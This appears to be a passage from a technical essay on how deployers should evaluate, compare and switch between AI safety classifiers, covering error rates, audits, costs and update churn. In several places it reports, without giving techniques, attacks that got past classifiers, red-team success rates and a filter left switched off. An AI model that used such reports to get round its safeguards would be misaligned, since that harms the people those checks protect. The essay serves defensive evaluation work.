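Bakshi accepts that meta-induction is optimal, as Schurz argues, but raises two problems for using this to justify ordinary induction. One is the identification problem: we must know which methods count as inductive before we can check their record. Schurz and Thorn have proposed identifying them with John Norton's theory, on which facts about a particular subject determine which inferences about it are good. Bakshi objects that this can conflict with judging methods by track record. Marie Curie inferred that radium chloride forms the same kind of crystals as barium chloride. On Norton's account, known facts about crystals made this a good inference at once, but it had no record of superior success. Companies can at least tell their classifiers apart, though when a vendor retrains a classifier, they must decide whether its old record still applies.

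The indetermination problem concerns methods that, like Goodman's "grue", have agreed with ordinary induction in every round so far but will differ later. Meta-induction gives them all the same weight because they have the same success rate, even though some will differ in the very next round. Bakshi concludes that meta-induction justifies at most some unspecified member of this group, so it does not justify ordinary induction even for now.

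Schurz would exclude such methods from the pool because they are more complex, meaning that the shortest program for each is longer. Bakshi replies that excluding them assumes they will not succeed, which is an inductive assumption about the world. This dispute does not affect the regret bound, which holds for whatever pool one picks. But if the pool contains only one of two methods with identical records, the preference for that method comes from the choice of pool and not from past success.

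Suppose a classifier A′ has output the same labels as A on all 1,000 messages but will output the opposite from now on. If the company adds A′ to its pool, the two have equal weights and cancel each other out on message 1,001. If A stays 95 per cent accurate, A′ will have about a fortieth of A's weight after 40 more messages. The company's regret stays within its limit throughout, but the company could not have worked out from the old record which of the two to trust on message 1,001.

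Unlike A and A′, ordinary near-equals such as A and B have already disagreed on some messages, so more data will show which is better. But a company could easily own a pair like A and A′. Two versions of one program might treat Portuguese messages differently, yet have agreed on every message so far because none has been in Portuguese. To choose between them, the company would have to test them on Portuguese messages from somewhere else.

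## What the track record of a safety classifier shows

A safety classifier is a program that flags harmful traffic to and from an AI system. It may check users' prompts, the system's answers, or the actions the system is about to take, such as making a payment. The deployer, the company that runs the system, can then block a flagged request, ask a person to review it, or send it to a less capable model.

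A deployer with several safety classifiers has much the same choice as the messaging company. But the company learned the truth about every message soon afterwards and counted all errors equally, and the deployer usually can't do either.

### What counts as harmful

The deployer must first decide what its classifiers should predict. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compares labels for prompts with labels for whole exchanges, using 6,000 prompts and seven language models' answers. On a checked sample of 1,050 exchanges, the two kinds of label agreed only 63 per cent of the time, mostly because the models often gave safe answers to malicious prompts. A classifier that flags malicious prompts will therefore seem to raise many false alarms if the deployer scores it by whole exchanges.

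Whether a prompt causes harm also depends on the model that the classifier protects. Of the 6,000 prompts, 509 drew a harmful answer from at least one model, but only 18 did so from all seven. Two human annotators and an AI judge all agreed on the label for only 90 per cent of the sample, so gaps of 0.1 percentage points, like A's lead over B, mean little.

### Rare events

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, so a million requests contain about 100 harmful ones. The miss rate is the share of harmful requests that a classifier lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags. If classifier A misses 10 of the harmful requests and flags 1,000 of the harmless ones, its miss rate is 10 per cent and its false alarm rate is 0.1 per cent. Only 90 of its 1,090 flags, or 8 per cent, are right. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports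 for a rare kind of injury, also warns that when about one case in a thousand is positive, false alarms outnumber true cases unless the false alarm rate is almost zero.

A million requests are enough to place the false alarm rate between 0.094 and 0.106 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The miss rate is estimated from only 100 cases and could be anywhere between 5 and 18 per cent.

Comparing two classifiers is even harder. Suppose their miss rates are 10 and 8 per cent and they disagree on 10 per cent of harmful requests. Using the sample-size formula given earlier, the deployer needs about 1,950 harmful requests to detect the gap with 80 per cent power. It will take about 20 million requests to collect that many. If their false alarm rates were 0.10 and 0.08 per cent and they disagreed on 0.1 per cent of harmless requests, about 200,000 requests would be enough to detect that gap.

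A useless safety classifier can have a higher success rate than a useful one. Classifier A makes 1,010 errors per million and is right 99.90 per cent of the time, but a classifier that never flags anything is right 99.99 per cent of the time. If the classifier that never flags anything were in the pool, imitate-the-best would choose it and a weighting rule would shift weight towards it.

### Unequal costs

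A deployer can compare classifiers by deciding how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. Suppose classifier A misses 10 harmful requests per million and flags 1,000 harmless ones, while classifier B misses 20 and flags 500. B makes about half as many errors, but A is better if one miss is worse than 50 false alarms, because A has 10 fewer misses and 500 more false alarms.

Researchers often use a ready-made score instead. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports the F2 score, which gives twice as much weight to recall (the share of harmful requests caught) as to precision (the share of flagged requests that are harmful). On the figures above, B scores higher than A (0.41 against 0.30), even though a deployer worried about missing harmful requests might well prefer A.

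The regret bounds can accommodate unequal costs if a miss counts as a loss of 1 and a false alarm as 1/c. For three classifiers and a million requests, the usual limit of √(n ln m/2) is then 741 misses, which is useless when only 100 requests are harmful. But a disagreement about a harmless request can change the loss by only 1/c, so it adds only 1/c² to the count of rounds in the bound. Suppose c is 50 and the three classifiers fail to agree on 20 harmful and 1,500 harmless requests. A rule that draws its label at random, with a learning rate set for these numbers, then has an expected regret of at most

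√((20 + 1,500/2,500) × ln 3/2)

which is about 3.4 misses. This assumes that the deployer eventually learns the truth about every disagreement.

A deployer can also trade one kind of error for the other by moving a classifier's cut-off. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) compares strict and loose settings of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B by F1, which weights recall and precision equally. The loose setting scored higher on one test set (82.8 to 68.9), and the strict one scored higher on another (91.4 to 76.0). To separate skill from strictness, *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares classifiers at the same false alarm rate. The deployer should match the rates on its own traffic, because they can change with the data. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) set several classifiers to block 1 per cent of one collection of harmless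 instructions and found that the same cut-offs did not keep that rate on other harmless collections.

How strict a classifier should be may depend on the subject. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology questions when it released its Claude Fable 5 model because misuse could be catastrophic. After retraining the classifier, the company reported that it diverted about 85 per cent fewer biology requests to a weaker model. For cybersecurity, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60 per cent fewer false positives, partly because the company now lets users search for software vulnerabilities. Some flags that used to count as correct would now count as false alarms, so a deployer should rescore old cases before comparing classifiers across such a change.

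### Feedback on flagged requests only

Reviewers mostly look at what a classifier flagged, so the deployer learns about false alarms but seldom about misses. Long, Helmbold and Littlestone studied this one-sided feedback in *Apple tasting* (2000). *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) traces the name to a packing plant example, where a learner judges apples by their appearance and finds out whether one is bad only by tasting it. Flagging a request corresponds to tasting an apple.

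An ordinary learning rule, which expects to hear about every mistake, can still work with one-sided feedback if it flags some requests at random.

1. When the rule would pass a request, flag it anyway with a small probability p.
2. Have someone review every flagged request.
3. Whenever a review shows that the rule was wrong, let the rule learn from it.

Over T requests, this adds at most pT false alarms. A mistake that the rule would have corrected at once now continues until a random flag reveals it, which takes 1/p occurrences on average. If the rule would make at most M₋ misses with full feedback, it can now make about M₋/p. The sum of the two is smallest at p = √(M₋/T). Adding the M₊ false alarms that the rule would make anyway gives the bound that Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, report from the original work:

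expected errors ≤ M₊ + 2√(T·M₋)

With a million requests and M₋ = 10, the rule flags 0.3 per cent of passed requests at random, or about 3,160. The bound also allows for about 3,160 misses, far more than the 100 harmful requests, because it doesn't assume that harm is rare. Raman and colleagues also prove that when no available rule is always right, regret still grows only about as fast as √T, apart from a logarithmic factor. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) shows that a learner doesn't need randomness if some rule is always right, but no real safety classifier meets that condition.

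One-sided feedback also distorts comparisons. Suppose A, the incumbent, catches 90 of 100 harmful requests, B catches 92, and 85 are caught by both. If reviewers see only what A flags, A appears to have caught all 90 known cases and B only 85. If reviewers also see what B alone flags, they find 7 more cases, and B correctly comes out ahead, 92 to 90. The deployer can make this comparison without finding the 3 requests that both classifiers miss.

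### Auditing what the classifier passed

Measuring how much harm gets past both classifiers requires examining requests that neither flagged. In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove that labels from flagged items alone can't put any useful limit on how much a filter missed. They also show that ruling out m misses among N₀ passed items takes on the order of N₀/m labels, even if the filter missed nothing.

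Auditing passed requests takes a lot of labelling when the harm is rare. To show with 95 per cent confidence that A missed fewer than 20 harmful requests among 999,000 passed ones, reviewers would have to label about 139,000 at random and find none harmful. If A had missed 10, the audit would probably find at least one and fail. A clean audit of 30,000 passed requests would show, with the same confidence, only that fewer than about 100 per million were harmful. A caught 90 harmful requests, so its miss rate could still be over 50 per cent.

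Reviewers can concentrate on requests that are more likely to be harmful, such as those just below the cut-off, and correct for this afterwards. *Counting the Uncounted* does this by weighting each sampled case by 1 divided by its chance of selection. Suppose reviewers label 3,000 requests in all: one in 5 of the 10,000 passed requests with the highest scores, and one in 989 of the other 989,000. Each harmful request found in the first group then counts as 5, and each one found in the second counts as 989. A single discovery in the second group would suggest that A misses more than nine in ten harmful requests, so the audit mainly shows what A misses near its cut-off.

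Even a good audit may come too late. If reviews take two weeks and the system handles a million requests a day, about 1,400 harmful requests arrive before the first results. If the miss rate rose from 10 to 30 per cent, about 280 more of them would get through.

### Attackers adapt

Deploying a classifier can raise its miss rate, as in the earlier example of senders who adjust their wording to it. This matters when a deployer tests a challenger in "shadow" mode, where it labels live traffic but its labels have no effect. The test gives a fair estimate of the challenger's false alarm rate, because ordinary users don't try to trigger false alarms. But the challenger's miss rate will probably be lower in the test than in use, because attackers have been adapting to the incumbent.

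Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how much a miss rate can depend on the attacker. An automated attack succeeded 74 per cent of the time against an unprotected model and 3 per cent of the time with a safety classifier added. A different attack with a thirtieth of the search budget succeeded 19 per cent of the time against the same classifier. Another detector scored a harmful prompt above a harmless one 93 per cent of the time in ordinary tests, but blocked none of the attacks designed to get past it.

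Retraining can make a classifier's old record too pessimistic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a method Amazon researchers found for getting past the model's cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the method in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The old classifier's record therefore no longer shows how often the current one misses attacks or flags harmless requests.

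### What developers have measured

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on classifiers in use. Its Constitutional Classifiers are trained on artificial examples based on a written list of permitted and forbidden content. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of attacks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this version also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or only 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

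In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare four later systems. They paid outside testers to search for serious weaknesses, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Test queries | Serious weaknesses | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for whole exchanges | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
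| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic describes the final refusal rate as an 87 per cent drop from 0.38 per cent, but the older rate is measured per conversation and the newer one per query. The final rate is about a third lower than the previous generation's in the table, and two of the other systems refused less often than the final one. These rates include correct refusals, so they are upper limits on the false-alarm rate.

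The counts of weaknesses are too small to rank the systems. If the previous generation and the final system were equally hard to break, and each query were an independent attempt, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the final system about 15 per cent of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 queries, and chance would produce a result that good between 4 and 5 per cent of the time. There is some evidence that the newer designs are better, but little evidence about which of them is best. The evidence is weaker still because testers' queries are not independent, and the questions and rewards changed between tests.

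### Independent comparisons

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available classifiers on 1,445 prompts, about two thirds of them harmful. The table shows the results for six of the classifiers, in per cent.

| Classifier | Success rate | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Success on public prompts | Success on new prompts |
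|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.3 | 18.0 | 8.8 | 91.0 | 33.8 |
| WildGuard-7B | 82.8 | 22.0 | 8.2 | 87.1 | 41.5 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 81.0 | 22.9 | 12.0 | 84.8 | 46.9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 59.9 | 42.4 | 35.9 | 60.9 | 51.0 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 55.5 | 50.1 | 34.3 | 56.2 | 49.7 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 48.4 | 78.2 | 2.7 | 51.1 | 24.8 |

The leading classifiers are about 2 percentage points apart, but the ranking depends on how common harmful prompts are. A version of LlamaGuard came last, with a success rate of 38.0 per cent. It misses over 95 per cent of harmful prompts but flags only 0.6 per cent of harmless ones. If 1 prompt in 10,000 were harmful, it would come first with a success rate of 99.4 per cent, and Qwen3Guard's rate would be 91.2 per cent.

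The ranking also changed on the 145 prompts that were new for this test, where Qwen3Guard fell from first place to fifth. Young suggests that some classifiers may have seen the public prompts in training. This is plausible, but 135 of the 145 new prompts were harmful, which favours classifiers that flag many prompts. The two best on the new prompts, LlamaGuard-3-1B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, also flagged more than a third of the harmless prompts in the full test. The 1.3-point gap between them on the new prompts comes from two prompts.

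A single classifier's results vary much more across test sets than the leading classifiers' results differ from one another. LlamaGuard-3-8B missed 78 per cent of harmful prompts in Young's test. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), the same model missed 15 per cent of one set of violations and 46 per cent of a set of attempts to misdirect AI agents, with false alarm rates of 9 and 10 per cent. *OpenGuardrails* compares 14 classifier versions on six test sets. Its developers' own classifier had the highest average F1, 87.1, and the next seven scored between 83.3 and 85.1, but no version came first on more than two sets.

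### Whether their errors overlap

Leading classifiers can share most of their errors. Young reports that Qwen3Guard's lead over WildGuard, about 36 prompts, is significant at the 0.1 per cent level under McNemar's test. A lead of that size is significant at that level only if there were at most about 120 prompts that one classifier got right and the other got wrong. Qwen3Guard made about 212 errors and WildGuard about 249, so they must have shared at least 170. On 291 prompts, at least seven of the ten classifiers erred, which is about twice as many prompts as one would expect if their errors were independent.

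Other classifiers disagree more. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), LlamaGuard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard flagged 14, 17 and 20 per cent of answers. The agreement scores imply that LlamaGuard and WildGuard labelled about 10 per cent of cases differently, and each of the other pairs about 14 to 16 per cent. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) reports that three classifiers flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 of the same 257,210 sentences. In *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026), most pairs of toxicity classifiers agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. Some of these disagreements probably arise because the classifiers define harm differently, so disagreement alone doesn't show that one classifier would catch another's mistakes.

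Alotaibi and Ahmed give the formula for how often two classifiers miss the same harmful request. If their miss rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the joint miss rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two classifiers that each miss 10 per cent of cases would both miss the same 1 per cent if their misses were independent, but 6.4 per cent if the correlation were 0.6. The researchers attacked seven safeguards separately and recorded which harmful tasks got past each. No two safeguards had results that were clearly less correlated than those from two runs of the same attack on an unprotected model, which had a correlation of 0.62. Much of the correlation between safeguards arose because some tasks were easier to get past any safeguard.

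Cunningham and colleagues found a more useful combination, which averages the scores of a classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity and one that reads only the text. These two classifiers' scores were less correlated than those of two text classifiers, and their average stopped more attacks than either classifier alone.

Blocking every prompt that any classifier flags also combines the classifiers' false alarms. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated from separate tests that the seven safeguards together would refuse 60 per cent of a set of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts. When they ran all seven at once, the safeguards refused 83 per cent.

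## Deciding when to switch between safety classifiers

Suppose a deployer tests two safety classifiers, A and B, on the same 2,000 harmful requests. A misses 80 of them, or 4 per cent, and B misses 72, or 3.6 per cent. Twenty requests get past both, 60 get past only A, and 52 get past only B. McNemar's test gives a z of 8/√112, or 0.76, so B's lead could easily be luck. Detecting a true gap of 0.4 percentage points with 80 per cent power would take about 27,500 harmful requests.

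The deployer currently uses A. Each classifier flags 0.5 per cent of harmless requests, including 0.1 per cent that both flag. The system handles a million requests a day, of which about 100 are harmful.

### Comparing the options by cost

To compare its options, the deployer has to put a price on each kind of error. In this invented example, a miss costs $2,000, a false alarm costs $1, and running one classifier on all traffic costs $500 a day. Real costs are hard to estimate, but choosing any option implies some view about them.

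| Option | Misses per day | False alarms per day | Running cost | Total daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay with A | 4.0 | 5,000 | $500 | $13,500 |
| Switch to B | 3.6 | 5,000 | $500 | $12,700 |
| Flag if either does | 1.0 | 9,000 | $1,000 | $12,000 |
| Flag only if both do | 6.6 | 1,000 | about $500 | $14,700 |
| Use A for some types of request and B for others | 2.4 | 5,000 | $500 | $10,300 |

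The test gives much better evidence for combining the classifiers than for replacing A with B. If the deployer flags whatever either classifier flags, it catches everything B catches and 52 of the 72 cases B misses, but the false alarm rate rises to 0.9 per cent. This costs $4,500 a day more than using B alone and prevents 2.6 misses a day, so it is worthwhile if a miss costs more than about $1,730.

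Flagging an item only when both classifiers flag it avoids 4,000 false alarms a day but adds 3 misses. The second classifier costs almost nothing to run because it checks only what the first one flags. This rule is cheaper than B alone if a miss costs less than about $1,330. Between these two limits, B alone is cheaper than either combination.

The limits depend on what happens to a flagged request. If the system sends it to a weaker model instead of refusing it, a false alarm might cost only 25 cents, and flagging requests that either classifier flags would be worthwhile once a miss costs more than about $580.

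MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, faced a similar choice when it combined several classifiers to grade models' answers. According to *AILuminate* (2025), the consortium chose the combination that let the fewest violations pass as acceptable and gave the most repeatable results. It keeps the exact formula secret so that developers can't tune their models to it.

Before paying for two classifiers, the deployer should test B alone with a lower cut-off. If B missed fewer than 20 of the test requests while flagging 0.9 per cent of harmless ones, A would add nothing useful. Cunningham and colleagues made their comparison fair in this way by setting every classifier and combination to the same refusal rate. Their best combination weighted its two classifiers' scores almost equally, but they chose the weights using the same attacks on which they measured the result.

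The second classifier may also need much less computing power than the first. In Cunningham and colleagues' final system, a check of the protected model's internal activity screens all traffic using almost no computing power, and a full classifier examines only about 5.5 per cent of it. Together they use 3.5 per cent of the computing power that the previous generation of safeguards needed, compared with 150 per cent for running a single large classifier on all traffic.

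### Different classifiers for different requests

The last row of the table assumes that the harmful requests fall into two types, with these results:

| Type | Requests | A misses | B misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 800 | 20 | 44 | 8 |
| Fraud | 1,200 | 60 | 28 | 12 |

The totals are the same as before, but A is clearly better on weapons (z = 3.5) and B on fraud (z = 4.0). Using A for weapons and B for fraud leaves 48 misses. Each request still goes through only one classifier, so false alarms don't increase, and the only added running cost is for sorting the requests.

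Sorting requests between the classifiers is the weak point, since people who send harmful requests often disguise them. If the deployer sends 30 per cent of harmful requests to the wrong classifier, this option does only as well as flagging every request that either classifier flags. It also needs testing on new requests, because anyone who tries enough ways of dividing 2,000 requests will find one where the classifiers seem to have different strengths.

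Real classifiers do differ in this way. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 classifiers on harmful requests from eight fields, and none was best in every field. The smaller of two Granite Guardian models had the highest F1 score in finance, law and education, while a classifier built on GPT-4o had the highest in social media. In education, the Granite Guardian model scored 80.0 and the GPT-4o classifier scored 62.9.

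The division also matters if the deployer can use only one classifier. Each day A misses about 1 weapons request and 3 fraud requests, while B misses about 2.2 and 1.4. B misses fewer requests in total, but A is the better choice if a missed weapons request is more than a third worse than a missed fraud request.

### The break-even rule

Suppose the deployer can't combine the classifiers and treats all misses alike. It should switch to B if the errors it expects to avoid are worth more than the switch costs. Let g be the expected gap in miss rates, N the number of harmful requests before the next review, c the cost of a miss and S the cost of switching. The deployer expects to avoid g × N misses, so it should switch if

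g × N × c > S

Any savings from fewer false alarms or lower running costs also go on the left side. This is ordinary expected-cost reasoning, and the numbers below are only illustrative.

Suppose switching costs $40,000 and the next review is in 90 days, after 9,000 harmful requests. If the deployer takes the measured gap of 0.4 points at face value, it expects 36 fewer misses, worth $72,000, and switches.

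But the measured gap is a poor estimate of the expected gap. Its standard error is √112/2,000, or 0.53 points, and the deployer probably knows that good classifiers seldom differ much. Suppose that, before the test, it would have guessed a gap of zero, give or take half a point. If both uncertainties follow normal curves, the expected gap is

0.4 × 0.5²/(0.5² + 0.53²) = 0.19 points

Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. After it, switching would avoid 17 misses and save $34,000, which is less than the switch costs. On these figures, the deployer should keep A for the next 90 days.

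### Looking further ahead

At a gap of 0.19 points, B saves about $377 a day and recovers the $40,000 cost of switching in 106 days. A deployer that expects to keep B for a year would save about $138,000 before that cost and should switch, even though z is only 0.76. If it required statistical significance, it would not make this switch. It might also make a bad one, because a gap of 0.05 points could be significant in a large enough test but would take 400 days to recover the cost.

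Counting only the requests before the next review is cautious, because B may well remain in use afterward without the deployer having to pay for the switch again. But assuming that today's gap will last would overstate the benefit. If retraining and new kinds of attack halve B's advantage every 60 days, its total future advantage equals only 87 days at today's rate, or about $33,000, and the deployer would never recover the $40,000 it spent on switching.

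The deployer can also wait and test more. Suppose it is planning for a year and thinks that B is equally likely to be 0.6 points better than A or 0.2 points worse. Each point is worth $2,000 a day, so switching now gains, on average,

0.2 × $2,000 × 365 − $40,000 = $106,000

If it could find out in 30 days which classifier is better, it would pay for the switch only when B is better. Its average gain would be

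½ × (0.6 × $2,000 × 335 − $40,000) = $181,000

A real test would leave some doubt. With the normal curves used above, waiting a month to test 3,000 more harmful requests gains about $115,000 on average, compared with $98,000 for switching at once. The extra test is worth doing if it costs less than about $17,000.

Waiting is valuable because a mistaken switch costs $40,000. If the deployer could switch to B and back for free, it would lose nothing by using B while it continued to test.

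### New errors on familiar cases

One drawback of switching is that the new classifier may fail on cases that the old one handled correctly. If the deployer replaces A with B, it will catch 60 requests in the test set that A missed, but miss 52 that A caught. Researchers call these 52 new errors negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as their share of all cases, which is 2.6 per cent here.

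*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) defines prediction churn as the share of cases whose label changes when one model replaces another. For yes/no classifiers, this is the disagreement rate, which is 5.6 per cent for A and B on harmful requests.

*Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) describes two further measures of how compatible an update is with the old model. Backward trust compatibility is the share of the old model's correct predictions that stay correct, and backward error compatibility is the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made. The switch from A to B scores 97 per cent on the first measure (1,868 of 1,920) but only 28 per cent on the second (20 of 72). Almost three quarters of B's misses would therefore be new to staff who had learned A's weaknesses.

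B also flags 4,000 harmless requests a day that A would have passed, and passes 4,000 that A would have flagged, so it raises no more false alarms than A. Users who had no trouble before will notice the new flags more than other users notice that their requests now get through. Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, warn that such label changes erode users' trust even when overall accuracy improves.

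Switching between models that perform almost equally well is particularly awkward, because the small improvement does little to offset the new errors. *MUSCLE* (2024), a study of language model updates, found more negative flips (cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) when the new model was only slightly better.

### Evidence from model updates

When a model is updated, these flips can be common and concentrated in important cases. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) compared five OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023 as detectors of toxic comments. On average, 10.9 per cent of predictions went from right to wrong when one model replaced another. In one of the two data sets, 90 per cent of these new errors were on toxic discussions, although only 42.5 per cent of the discussions were toxic. The new errors weren't confined to borderline cases. For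 64 per cent of the errors, the model gave the same answer all 20 times it was run on the text.

Newer models still behave this way. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, used language models to grade how well passages answer search queries. With the instructions unchanged, 2.3 per cent of grades went from right to wrong in one update and 28 per cent in another. The 28 per cent must be a share of all grades, although the paper describes it as a share of the old model's correct grades, because accuracy fell from about 58 to 37 per cent, which is too large a drop for the paper's description to be right. The new model therefore got nearly half of the formerly correct grades wrong.

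Safety classifiers can also get worse at one task while improving overall. Kang and colleagues found that LlamaGuard's average F1 score on Instagram's content rules rose from 29 to 61 between its first and fourth versions, but its score on hate speech fell from 78 to 73 between the third and fourth. On requests that break European data-protection rules, its score fell from 64 in the second version to 33 in the third and 6 in the fourth.

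Resistance to attack needs a separate check. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes how an updated model can still classify a case correctly but fail under an attack on it that the old model withstood. A deployer should therefore keep the attacks that A stopped and try them all on B.

Developers can reduce churn by training the new classifier partly on the old one's outputs. *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is equivalent to limiting churn during training. Lower churn makes replacement smoother, but it probably also makes the new classifier less useful to run alongside the old one.

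Adam and colleagues instead keep both versions and combine their predictions. A related idea is to use the new model but send its riskiest cases to the old one. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried this on 10 per cent of cases. Of three examples they describe, only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, because the old model got some cases wrong that the new one had got right.

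### Other costs of switching

The deployer has to set a new cut-off for B, because a score of 0.8 from B may not mean the same thing as 0.8 from A. OpenAI warns users of its moderation service that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so rules based on its scores may need recalibration. One user, adharbertwork, reported in *Omni-moderation-latest is way too sensitive* that flags rose from about 10 to about 1,000 a day in a trial of a new version with custom cut-offs. This is one unverified account, but it shows how badly an old cut-off might fit a new model.

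Calibration on public data may not be enough. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to refuse 0.1 per cent of the chats in a public dataset, but on real traffic one refused about twice as often as the other.

Other parts of the system may depend on the old classifier. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (2020) advises developers to consider this before deciding to update. For example, Cunningham and colleagues' final system determines whether to block using a weighted average of two classifiers' scores, with weights of 55 and 45 per cent. Replacing either classifier could make both the weights and the cut-off wrong.

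Testing against attackers can cost more than everything else. Cunningham and colleagues' final system went through an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts to break it. At an assumed $100 an hour, that much testing would cost about $174,000. The deployer would need 15 months to recover this from B's expected saving of $377 a day.

Switching classifiers can also inconvenience users. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that users of Claude Fable 5 might see more false positives while the company adapted its classifiers to new threats. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" just after the launch got a user moved to a weaker model, though the same question soon got a normal answer.

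### Running the challenger unseen

Before a routine switch, the deployer can run B in shadow mode alongside A. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system this way for a month, from December 2025 to January 2026, to measure how much traffic it would refuse.

Such a run shows little about misses, because harmful requests are so rare. In the example, A and B disagree on about 8,000 harmless requests a day and only 5 or 6 harmful ones. Reviewers would have to read about 240,000 of these requests in a month to find about 170 harmful ones. The deployer will learn more about misses from a labelled set of recent attacks, but still needs to audit a random sample of what both classifiers passed to find kinds of harm that the set leaves out.

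An audit should also confirm that the classifier is switched on. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap. Comparing miss rates can't reveal such a gap, since the comparison covers only traffic that reaches the classifiers. A simple check is to send three known harmful requests through every route each day. If A works as it did in the test and its errors are independent, it will miss all three only about once in 16,000 days.

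The deployer should decide before the shadow run what result would justify a switch. From the reasoning above, a plan for a routine upgrade might have four parts:

1. Fix the test requests and the end date, or use an anytime-valid test if staff will look at the results along the way.
2. Set B's cut-off on the deployer's own traffic so that it flags as many harmless requests as A.
3. Switch only if the expected saving, after shrinkage, exceeds the cost of switching.
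4. Don't switch if B is clearly worse on any serious type of harm.

Ma and colleagues recommend something like the last condition. They argue that single predictions change too often to serve as tests and that overall accuracy leaves out too much, so developers should set limits for each type of case. In the example, this condition rules out replacing A with B, because B would miss more than twice as many weapons cases.

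If B passes, the deployer could start by using it for 5 per cent of users. In a week, B would handle 350,000 requests, enough to reveal a problem with false alarms. Only about 35 of those would be harmful. That is too few to measure B's miss rate, but it limits the damage if B is much worse than the tests suggested.

### Emergencies

Suppose a new trick for getting past A spreads online, and soon a tenth of harmful requests use it. A misses 90 per cent of these requests and B misses 5 per cent. Switching to B would prevent 8.5 misses a day, saving $17,000 a day, and would pay for itself in less than three days. Running B in shadow for a month first would cost about $510,000 in extra misses.

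The deployer also needs much less evidence, because the gap is so large. Suppose it tries the trick ten times, B catches nine attempts that A misses, and the two agree on the tenth. If the classifiers were equally good at catching the trick, the chance of a split this lopsided would be 0.4 per cent. It makes sense to switch after a day of basic checks and do the rest of the testing afterwards. This lower standard of evidence should apply only to a specific failure that staff can reproduce, because otherwise any unlucky week could count as an emergency.

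Anthropic's own updates in 2026 differed in a similar way. Anthropic spent several weeks on the August change to its biology classifier, rewriting the classifier's rules, consulting experts, retraining it and checking that harmful requests still triggered it. The June change to its cybersecurity classifier was more urgent. It followed a US export-control order of June 12, which led the company to suspend the model for all users, and the new classifier was ready by June 30. Anthropic accepted more false alarms in return for blocking the reported technique, and a US government centre tested both the old and the new safeguards. Attackers couldn't exploit the old classifier while the company trained its replacement because the model was offline, a protection most deployers won't have.

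Anthropic has also proposed scoring each way around a safeguard on four points: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. In the break-even rule, the first two mainly affect how much harm a miss does, and the last two mainly affect how many misses to expect before the next review. Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary countermeasures for the most severe cases as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

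### Keeping a way back

After switching to B, the deployer can keep A running in shadow mode with its old settings for 30 days, at a cost of $15,000. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that B has a hidden fault, adding 10 misses a day at a total cost of $20,000 a day, and that restoring A from scratch would take two weeks. Keeping A ready then saves an expected 0.1 × 14 × $20,000, or $28,000, which is more than the $15,000 it costs.

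Switching back to the old classifier also changes labels. In the example, the deployer would again miss 60 test requests that B catches, while catching 52 that B misses. Yu and colleagues found that one update made 6.7 per cent of grades newly wrong, while reversing it would have made 21.8 per cent newly wrong. The difference of about 15 points is the accuracy gained from the update. Switching back is therefore a good remedy for a serious fault in the new model, but a poor response to complaints about individual new errors.

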